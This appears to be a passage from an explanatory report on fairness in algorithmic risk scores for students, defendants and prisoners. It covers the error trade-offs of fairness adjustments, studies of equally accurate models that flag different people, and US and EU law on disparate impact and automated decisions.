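In this study, "positive" means a prediction of success, whereas Wisconsin flags students who are predicted not to succeed. A false positive here is therefore a struggling student whom the model expects to do well and who never appears on an advisor's list. The table shows what share of the students who did not complete their programme on time went unflagged. The researchers ran each method twice, once to even out results by gender and once to even them out between Canadian and international students.

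| Adjustment | Women missed | Men missed | International students missed | Domestic students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| GetFair | 61% | 45% | 56% | 50% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 56% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Reject option | 50% | 34% | 58% | 38% |
| Modification with bias scores | 84% | 73% | 55% | 44% |
| Bias mitigation | 56% | 41% | 77% | 44% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 12% | 12% | 9% | 16% |

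The fifth row shows what the title means by theatre. The method aimed at equal opportunity, which here means that women and men who will succeed are equally likely to go unflagged. It closed the gap almost completely, leaving more than 99 percent of both groups unflagged, but it did this by flagging hardly anyone, so most of the students who needed help were no longer flagged. A college that tracked only the equal opportunity figure would record this as an improvement.

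The method in the last row flagged about half of all students, which makes its result less impressive than it looks. McConvey and colleagues calculate that at a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The method also wrongly flagged half of the international students who were going to succeed, compared with 2 percent before. The reject option missed fewer women and men too, partly because it flagged more people.

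Bias mitigation went wrong because the researchers' version assumed that the smaller group in the data was the disadvantaged one and changed predictions in its favour. International students were the smaller group, so the method removed flags from 706 of them. But the model already predicted success for 92 percent of international students and only 76 percent of domestic ones. McConvey and colleagues say that the method helped a group that was "already advantaged" on this measure. Fewer flags also meant less help, so the change would not have benefited international students who were struggling. Whether a group is better off with fewer flags depends on whether a flag brings stigma or support.

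Before any adjustment, the model also missed 67 percent of struggling students over 35, compared with 43 percent of those under 25. Among students who went on to succeed, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of women, 7 percent of men and a third of those whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, a category that includes non-binary students. The test data included only 42 students in this last group, about six of whom were wrongly flagged, and no method could learn much from so few.

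These exact rates come from the replica, and the vendor's model may make different mistakes. The label is also crude, because a student who transfers to another institution counts as unsuccessful, just like one who fails. Some students probably succeeded because an advisor helped them, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

### When a flag is a barrier

Remedial placement is also meant to help students by giving them time to catch up. The community college trial by Bergman and colleagues tested whether the right students were getting that help. It randomly assigned new students to be placed either in the usual way, mostly by a test, or by an algorithm that combined test scores with other information such as high school grades. The algorithm predicted whether a student would pass the college-level course, so a positive prediction was good for the student. Staff at each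 college chose the placement thresholds.

The algorithm raised the share of students placed directly into college-level courses by roughly 30 percentage points in English and less than 10 in mathematics. Pass rates in those courses did not drop, as they should have if the test had been keeping back mainly students who were not ready. The old placements had evidently held back many students who could have passed.

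The gains were largest in English, where the algorithm improved on a poor test even though selective labels had made its predictions less accurate.

The algorithm also generally narrowed the gaps between demographic groups in college-level placement and remedial course-taking. Most groups gained, and the gaps narrowed mainly because some gained more than others. An earlier report on the same trial, *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (Barnett, Kopko and colleagues, 2020), found that placement rates rose for every group by sex, race or income except men in mathematics.

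Better placement had a smaller effect on what students achieved. After three terms, students in the algorithm group were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have completed college-level English with at least a C. Their early lead in mathematics had disappeared by then. Many students in the comparison group had reached the same course later.

The effects were larger for students whose placement the algorithm changed. Students it moved up into a college-level course were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to complete one within three terms than similar students who stayed in remedial courses, while students it moved down were 8 to 10 points less likely. Remedial courses therefore held back students near the borderline, and the worse mistake was to flag someone who could have passed. In Ontario, where a flag leads to a meeting with an advisor, the worse mistake is probably to miss a student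 who needs help.

The clearest losers in the trial are the students whom the algorithm moved down. The old test would have let them into the college-level course, but the new system, though more accurate on average, kept them out. A college could avoid this by using the algorithm only to move students up. It would then admit some students who were likely to fail, but they would at least have a chance to pass.

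## Can an unfair system be repaired, and at what cost?

Developers who find that a tool makes more errors for some groups than others can change the records the model learns from, the way it learns, or the thresholds that turn its scores into decisions. All of these repairs use people's race or sex at some stage, so an institution that has never recorded this information would have to collect or estimate it first. The repairs also involve a trade-off, because the rule that satisfies a fairness criterion is rarely the one that makes the fewest harmful mistakes.

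### Changing the data or the training

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A reoffended, as did 300 of the 1,000 in group B. If reoffending were unrelated to group, each group would have had 400 reoffenders. The developer gives each reoffender a weight of 400 / 500 = 0.8 in group A and 400 / 300 = 1.33 in group B. People who did not reoffend get a weight of 600 / 500 = 1.2 in group A and 600 / 700 = 0.86 in group B. In the weighted records, both groups have a base rate of 40 percent, so group membership alone no longer predicts reoffending.

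Reweighting doesn't guarantee that the model will satisfy any fairness criterion. If people in group A have more prior convictions, the model may still give them higher scores. If the base rates of 50 and 30 percent are accurate, reweighting trains the model to underestimate risk in group A and overestimate it in group B.

A more forceful change to the data, described in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), replaces each risk score with the person's rank within their own group. A Black defendant who is riskier than 90 percent of Black defendants gets the same new score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90 percent of white defendants. A single threshold then flags the same share of each group, which satisfies independence.

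Developers can instead change what the model tries to achieve in training. A model normally looks for the formula with the fewest errors. With a penalty, it minimises

error rate + *w* × gap between the groups

where *w* is a weight that the developer chooses. Suppose one formula has an error rate of 30 percent and a gap of 20 points, and another has an error rate of 32 percent and a gap of 5 points. With *w* = 0.1 the totals are 32 and 32.5, so the model picks the first. With *w* = 0.2 they are 34 and 33, and it picks the second. A constraint does the same job by setting a limit, for example that the gap may not exceed 5 points. Either way, the developer needs control of the training, which a college that buys its scores from a company does not have.

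### Changing the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues leave the model alone and adjust its output to satisfy separation. Their method has five steps:

1. For each group, try every possible threshold and record the false positive rate and the true positive rate, which is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve for each group. It starts where the tool flags nobody and ends where it flags everybody.
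2. Look for a point where the curves meet. Separation requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so the authority can set each group's threshold at that point. The two thresholds will often be different scores.
3. If the curves meet only at their ends, or at a point with too many errors, allow randomising. Applying one threshold to some members of a group and a second threshold to the rest, chosen at random, gives a pair of rates on the straight line between two points of the curve. Each group can then reach any point between its curve and the diagonal line that represents guessing.
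4. Among the points that both groups can reach, pick the one where errors cost least.
5. In a group that can reach this point only by randomising, use two thresholds. Flag everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and flip a weighted coin for the people in between.

Suppose the tool predicts less well for group A, and the best point on its curve is a false positive rate of 20 percent and a true positive rate of 60 percent. In group B, the threshold with a false positive rate of 20 percent catches 64 percent of reoffenders, so the rates do not match. But a stricter threshold gives 15 and 57 percent, and a more lenient one gives 35 and 69 percent. If the authority applies the lenient threshold to a random quarter of group B, the rates are

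false positives: 15 + 0.25 × (35 − 15) = 20 percent

true positives: 57 + 0.25 × (69 − 57) = 60 percent

In group B, 176 people have scores between the two thresholds, and the authority flags 44 of them by tossing the coin. It wrongly flags 140 people, as it would with the single threshold, but it catches 180 reoffenders instead of 192, and nobody in group A is better off.

The coin also creates a new inequality. A person in group B with a score between the thresholds has a 25 percent chance of being flagged, while a person in group A with the same score is either certain to be flagged or certain not to be. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) discusses this problem. Equal opportunity requires only one of the two rates to match, so a separate threshold for each group is enough and no coin is needed.

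The methods make different demands:

| Method | What the developer needs | Whose group membership it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Past records and the ability to retrain the model | People in the past records |
| Ranks within groups | Scores of past and new people | People in the past records and each new person |
| Penalty or constraint | Control of the training | People in the past records |
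| Group thresholds | Scores, and error rates for each group | People in the past records and each new person |

Group thresholds are the easiest repair to add to a tool that someone else built, since Hardt and colleagues' method requires only totals for each group, not the model or the individual files. But the authority must treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which may be unlawful.

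Hardt and colleagues estimated how fairness criteria would affect a lender's profit, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed the lender makes money on anyone with a default risk below 18 percent. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, separation 80.2 percent and independence 69.8 percent. Separation lowers profit because the lender has to predict as poorly for every group as for the group with the least accurate scores.

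Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in adjusting thresholds, because the lender then loses money on poor predictions and so has a reason to improve them. The argument is weaker for parole, where poor predictions harm prisoners and possible victims rather than the board. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better data first and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

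### What would fairness constraints cost in Broward County?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made a similar estimate for bail, measuring added violent crime instead of lost profit. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained their own model, without using race, to predict an arrest for a violent offence within two years. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. They looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk.

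The best rule uses one risk threshold for everyone when there is no fairness constraint, and a separate threshold for each race when the constraint is independence or equal false positive rates. To prove this for false positive rates, suppose a rule detains some low-risk people and releases riskier people of the same race. Releasing the low-risk people lowers the false positive rate quickly, because most of them would not have committed a violent crime. The court can then detain a larger number of high-risk people before the rate returns to its old level, so the original rule was not the best.

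They also tested a weaker form of independence, which requires equal detention rates only among people with a similar number of earlier convictions. Each constrained rule had these effects, compared with the single threshold:

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
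| Independence among people with similar records | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" means only that the court would have released the person under the single threshold. Out of 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300. Under independence, 51 of those 300 are low risk, and 51 riskier people go free in their place. The 9 percent increase in violent crime is relative to a fairly small number. If, say, 60 of the 700 released defendants would have committed a violent crime under the single threshold, the increase amounts to five or six more.

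The single threshold has a drawback too, since it detains 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for violence, it detains 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

The calculation behind these figures treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and a month in jail as equally harmful to everyone, although jail does more damage when, for example, the defendant is the only carer of young children. It ignores long-term effects and assumes that the court follows the rule exactly. It also measures crime by arrests, so bias in who gets arrested could make the cost look larger than it is. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this bias matters less for violent offences.

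The study's choice of defendants may also make violence look more common than it was. The study kept anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years, but kept others only if they had spent two years free. Barenstein later found that a similar rule had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's file.

The 4 to 9 percent loss is relative to the best use of the new model, which no court was using. A court that switched from COMPAS to a constrained version of a better model would lose less, and might gain, but the study does not include that comparison.

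### Equally accurate models that flag different people

The Broward estimate measures what is lost when a single set of scores is adjusted to meet a fairness definition. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) dispute the common assumption that each prediction problem has a single best model. If the best achievable model is wrong about one person in a group of ten, there can be ten models with the same accuracy, each wrong about a different person. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. In practice, the alternatives come from small choices during development, such as which facts to include or which records to train on.

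Equally accurate models can flag different shares of each group, so a developer may be able to narrow a gap with almost no loss of accuracy by searching for a model with a smaller one. The developer needs data on group membership only to test the finished models, not to train them or score new people. Black and colleagues cite a study of a criminal risk tool that found models with accuracy within 1 percent of the original and a racial gap in flags more than 10 percent smaller. If that is a relative reduction, a gap of 20 points would shrink to about 18.

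Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to approve loans, let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants less often than white ones. The monitor tried different combinations of inputs and different training settings. One alternative model narrowed the gaps in approvals for Black and Hispanic applicants, and its accuracy matched the original's within a narrow margin of statistical uncertainty. Another narrowed the gaps further, but its accuracy matched the original's only within a wider margin.

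Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. The search had taken almost two years, during which the company had changed its model. Two of the article's authors had advised a civil rights organisation that was party to the agreement, though they relied only on the public reports. The case supports their claim that alternatives exist, but it also shows that people can disagree about what counts as equally accurate.

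Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate how accurate a tool has to be before equal treatment necessarily makes it less useful. They measure usefulness as the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. Suppose the multiple is 1. A perfect tool flags 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. The way to flag equal shares with the smallest loss of usefulness is to wrongly flag 200 more people in group B. The tool then wrongly flags 200 of the 1,200 people in both groups who should not be flagged, a false positive rate of 17 percent, and its usefulness falls from 100 to 83.

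Any tool that scores 83 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and flags the same share of both groups. The tool described earlier, which catches 60 percent of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags 320 of the 1,200 people who do not reoffend, scores 33, well below that limit. But the calculation uses people's actual outcomes to decide whom to flag, as Bell and colleagues' solver did. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic model may not be able to reach these alternatives.

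They also tried a realistic search. Using census records, they trained up to 100 versions of a model on random samples of the same data and kept the one with the smallest gap in a separate set of records. On a third set, the gap was smaller on average and the usefulness no lower. The third set is an important safeguard because, with enough freedom, anyone can build a model that looks accurate and fair on old records but fails with new people. Finding the very best alternative can be computationally infeasible, but they prove that a developer with full information about the population can get close to it efficiently.

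The Broward estimate is compatible with multiplicity because it measures the loss from removing a gap completely, whereas these searches mostly made gaps smaller. The room for improvement also shrinks as predictions get better, and Black and colleagues accept that with unlimited data there would be only one best model. Their claim that a less discriminatory alternative "almost always" exists is therefore plausible if any meaningful reduction counts, but it gives little indication of how large the reduction will be.

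### How often do equally good models disagree about the same prisoner?

If equally accurate models flag different people, whether a prisoner gets a flag may depend on a developer's arbitrary choice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often this happens with data from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009. The data covered 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. People counted as reoffending only if they returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, a stricter criterion than rearrest.

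Singh and Castillo trained simple points-based models, then searched for the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, allowing the error to rise by at most one percentage point. This produced 78 models, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

Two models picked at random gave a person the same result 91 percent of the time. Nearly 70 percent of people got the same result from all 78 models, although the models weighted the same facts very differently. For the other 30 percent or so, most close to the threshold, the result depended on the model. The models disagreed less than those in earlier studies of COMPAS and similar data, perhaps because all 78 had to meet the same extra requirements.

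Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so a person is flagged only if all the models agree. They compare this to giving an accused person the benefit of the doubt. The middle column below shows the average for ten models of the same type, trained without the search for small gaps.

| | RisCanvi | Single new model | Lowest of 78 scores |
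|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 43% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 84% | 17% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 65% | 71% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

About 29 percent of the people released in 2019 returned to prison, so the lowest-score policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people than a single new model but misses about 77 more who return. The policy is better if missing someone who returns is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who does not.

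The policy's higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because never flagging anyone would also have been right about 71 percent of the time. Raising one model's threshold might give much the same result, but the study does not compare the two. The near-equal false positive rates may also be partly due to chance, since the gap between them was 14.2 points in the training data.

Prisoners might prefer the old tool, RisCanvi, because it wrongly flagged about 70 of the people who did not return, while the lowest-score policy would wrongly flag about 370. The new models spread errors more evenly between groups and catch far more of the people who return, but they do so by flagging many more people. In Catalonia, staff and judges consider the flag but make the decision themselves, so the harm depends on how much weight they give it.

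### Changing what follows from a score

Fairness constraints can also hurt the people they were meant to help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which such constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off, and several of the adjustments tested at the Ontario college increased the number of struggling students who were missed. An institution can often do more by changing the decision than by adjusting the score.

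One option is to learn more about people before deciding. The Catalan study gives some evidence that this helps, although it added more records of past outcomes rather than new facts about each prisoner. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the official rules for deciding who counts as having reoffended, which let them train models on about 10,000 releases instead of RisCanvi's roughly 1,000. Accuracy, averaged over people who returned and people who did not, rose from 55 to about 70 percent. An authority could also hold longer interviews in the 30 percent of cases where the models disagreed. Singh and Castillo did not test this, so its benefit is unknown.

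Another option is to offer more places or more help, so that fewer people lose out because of a wrong prediction. The best evidence comes from the community college trial, where many more students went straight into college-level English and pass rates did not fall. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Baumann worked with the county's human services department on a system that finds tenants to contact about rental assistance. A false positive there wastes some of the county's outreach but does not threaten a tenant's liberty. Better targeting does not increase the budget, though, so someone in need can still miss out.

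An institution can also make a flag less harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervising risky defendants in the community instead of holding them in jail. In the earlier parole example, where a flag meant 24 extra months, people who would not have reoffended served an average of 9.6 extra months in group A and 4.1 in group B. If a flag meant six extra months, the averages would fall to 2.4 and 1.0, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 5.5 months to 1.4 with no change to any score.

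Two field trials summarised by Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that risk tools can support milder treatment. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, a risk tool reduced the burden on people under supervision without a significant rise in reoffending. In Virginia, randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Their defendants were nearly twice as likely to be released as those at other agencies, and the people they released were less risky on average. The summary gives no results by race, so it does not show whether the tools narrowed the racial gap.

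The last option is to stop using the tool. Black and colleagues write that some algorithms are too flawed to use, and that searching for alternatives will not fix them. This is an argument rather than a finding, and how convincing it is depends on what replaces the tool. When England replaced its calculated A-level grades with teachers' grades, the gap in top grades between private schools and comprehensives hardly changed. In Louisiana, ending the requirement for a low score would let the parole board consider people like Calvin Alexander again, but they would still need a unanimous vote.

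## What does the law require?

US anti-discrimination law rests on two ideas. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the idea later spread to housing and credit law. Congress added disparate impact to the employment statute in 1991. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

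A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. The complainant shows that a practice causes a sizeable gap between groups. The institution can answer that it needs the practice, for example because a test predicts who will do the job well. The complainant can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap, which is one reason researchers search for equally accurate models that flag different people.

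None of these rules is the same as a statistical criterion:

| Legal rule | Nearest criterion | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Unawareness | Using a proxy on purpose also counts, even if the formula omits race |
| Disparate impact | Independence | An institution may keep an unequal result that it can justify |
| State laws on insurance prices | Sufficiency | Prices must "reflect equitably" the expected costs, but no figure has to match across groups |

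Separation is missing because neither the US civil rights statutes nor the EU's equality directives mention equal error rates.

The law could hardly require independence without allowing justified departures from it. Suppose 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B reoffend, and a tool flags exactly those people. It clears 50 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B. Group A's rate of favourable decisions is 71 percent of group B's, so the tool fails the 80 percent rule even though it makes no errors.

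An institution that defends such a gap will usually show that its score predicts the outcome, which is closer to Northpointe's evidence than to ProPublica's. This evidence is only as good as the label used to measure the outcome.

### When the repair is itself discrimination

If federal prisons adopted the rule described earlier to equalise PATTERN's false positive rates for Black and white men, most medium-rated Black men would lose their flag, while medium-rated white men would keep theirs. A white prisoner could then claim disparate treatment, arguing that he lost credits because of his race. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government sorts people by race, so the prisons would have to prove that they had a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act on it, and few policies pass that test. The law might therefore permit the unequal error rates but prohibit this way of correcting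 them.

US employment law limits both disparate impact and the ways employers can correct it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute, also banned employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because the results would have left Black candidates without promotions. The Supreme Court ruled for the candidates who had done well, holding that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case, not just a fear of being sued. The Court did not object to designing a fairer exam beforehand. By that reasoning, a developer who compares several models and picks the one with the smallest gap is probably safer than one who later sets a threshold for each race, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on either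 practice for risk scores.

In education, the leading case is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race in admissions. A college that required a lower predicted grade from Black applicants, to even out its prediction errors across racial groups, would be openly doing what the Court prohibited. The case was not about course placement or dropout warnings, but a tool that uses a student's race as an input, as Wisconsin's did, would now be hard to defend.

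The law gives institutions more freedom to use race-neutral rules. A selective public high school in Virginia began reserving places for the best students at each local middle school, partly to admit a more diverse class. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2024. US courts also accept classifications by sex more readily than classifications by race, which helps explain why PATTERN can have separate scales for men and women.

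### Loomis and the warnings on COMPAS

The best-known US ruling on a risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, from July 2016. Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check its accuracy because the company that makes COMPAS kept its workings secret, that he was being judged by other people's conduct, and that the score took his sex into account.

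The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score along with other evidence. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they have to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps secret how it weights the factors and calculates the score;
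- the score identifies groups of high-risk people, not particular individuals;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority defendants as high risk;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court accepted that including sex as a factor makes predictions more accurate, and it saw no discriminatory purpose in doing so. The Broward data on women support the accuracy claim.

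The decision was a compromise. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that the court allowed COMPAS "by circumscribing its use", according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. The tool's maker, equivant, treated the decision as a victory. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* stresses that the score had not determined the sentence, because the judge had independent reasons. But a judge swayed by a high score can still find other reasons to write down. The warnings also include no instructions for judges, so a judge who reads that studies have raised questions about race can't tell whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 5.

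Loomis relied only on due process, so the court never decided whether unequal error rates are discrimination. Its ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. It requires notice and limits how scores may be used, but it does not require scores to meet a standard of fairness. Louisiana's parole law allows a score to be decisive, which Wisconsin's judges may not do. The constitutional doubts about that law concern retroactive punishment rather than errors.

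### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A prisoner who could prove that a score's errors fall mostly on Black people would still struggle to win in a US federal court. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution, which forbids only intentional discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers schools, hospitals, prisons and others that take federal money, also forbids only intentional discrimination. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect. But since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private people have not been able to sue under those regulations, as the National Law Review explains, so enforcement has depended on the government.

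The federal government has now largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to give such cases low priority. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025, and the Department of Education (2026) did the same on July 24, 2026, both without the usual public comment. The Department of Transportation made a similar change, and so did the health department, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A 2026 rule also removed the "effects test" from the federal regulation on credit discrimination, and fair housing groups have sued over it.

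The first of these rules matters for parole. Louisiana, for example, developed TIGER with a federal grant. Until December 2025, the Justice Department could have asked a state prison system that took its money to justify a score with a racially unequal effect. The department now asks only whether the state meant to discriminate.

Supporters of rescinding the disparate-impact rules say that this form of liability causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Justice Department argues that an institution that fears liability for an unequal result "is coerced to proactively consider race". The Department of Education adds that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation. Sixty civil rights and education groups replied in a joint letter that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts have recognised the standard for decades (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds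 disparate impact rule*, 2026).

The supporters have a point about incentives, since the surest way to avoid a complaint is to equalise results by race. But the claim about demographic data describes only the first step of the usual test and omits the chance to justify the gap. An intent-only rule also misses unintended harms. The hospital tool that predicted cost passed over sick Black patients, though nobody seems to have meant it to, and disparate impact was the doctrine best suited to such a case.

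Federal policy isn't entirely consistent, either. The law firm Pillsbury points out that in July 2025 the attorney general advised federally funded institutions to check the racial impact of neutral criteria, five months before the Justice Department stopped treating such an impact as a violation.

The retreat has limits because agencies can change their own regulations but not acts of Congress. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring unconstitutional, but the employment statute still prohibits disparate impact and workers can still sue, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). State laws also remain, and fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing theirs, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA,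 2026). This may lead to a further dispute, because the 2025 order also told the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

### Colorado replaces a duty with disclosure

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI, which would have required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. Technology companies objected to its costs, the federal government opposed it, and Elon Musk's company x.AI sued. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

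Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool materially influences a decision about education, insurance, jobs, housing, credit, health care or essential public services. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), does not list criminal justice. Developers have to document a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Institutions have to tell people they are using the tool and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

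A student placed in a remedial course by an algorithm could probably use these rights to correct a mistyped grade. The rights would help less if the student's data were accurate but the tool misjudged the student's group more often, because the law does not require anyone to calculate error rates by group. It requires documents, notice and review, but does not require anyone to test the tool for fairness or make its results fair.

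Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Existing discrimination law still applies, and SB26-189 sets out how to divide the blame between a tool's developer and its user. It also cancels contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of a tool, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That may give colleges and insurers a reason to test a tool before they buy it. Colorado's separate insurance law bans unfair discrimination, which comes closer to requiring a particular result.

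### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than Colorado's law because it makes developers look for bias. It lists uses that count as high-risk, and the list covers much of parole, insurance and education:

- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, for police and for authorities that carry out sentences;
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but not car insurance;
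- deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, and assessing what level of education someone should get.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned predictions of crime based solely on a person's profile or personality traits. It still allows reoffending tools that support a human assessment based on facts about past crimes, but classifies them as high-risk.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and life and health insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The act doesn't specify which rates to compare or how large a gap is acceptable, and it leaves the meaning of discrimination to other EU laws. A developer could therefore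 check a tool's calibration, find no bias by that measure, and never report its false positive rates.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, had opposed the package of changes as a rollback of protections. The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A life insurer that starts using a model before December 2027 doesn't have to comply until it changes the design significantly, while such systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It is also unclear whether every points table counts as AI, since the act does not cover systems that only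 follow rules written by people.

The 2026 regulation also lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias, if no other data would work and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. A car insurer could do this, but the regulation does not require it to check for bias.

### SCHUFA and the right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, and a woman who was refused a loan by a bank that had seen her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that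 the bank made the decision. The Court rejected this argument because the two companies could then split the process between them and leave the customer unprotected. The ruling makes it harder for institutions to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on a score, which they had long assumed they could do.

The same reasoning would apply to a company that sells risk scores to life insurers, or dropout predictions to colleges, if the insurers' or colleges' staff nearly always follow the score. The Court did not define how strongly someone has to rely on a score, so a college whose advisors overrule it in one case in ten can't be sure whether the ruling applies.

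The right also offers only limited protection. Institutions may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, they must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. The regulation's non-binding preamble mentions preventing discriminatory effects, but the right itself does not require any particular error rate. A human reviewer who sees one file cannot tell whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another.

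A separate EU directive with a similar rule covers police and prisons. The SCHUFA ruling did not decide whether a parole score that officials nearly always follow counts as a decision under that directive. The directive lets national law authorise fully automated decisions if the person affected can obtain human intervention. An EU country could therefore pass a law like Louisiana's only if prisoners with a moderate score could ask a person to look at their case.
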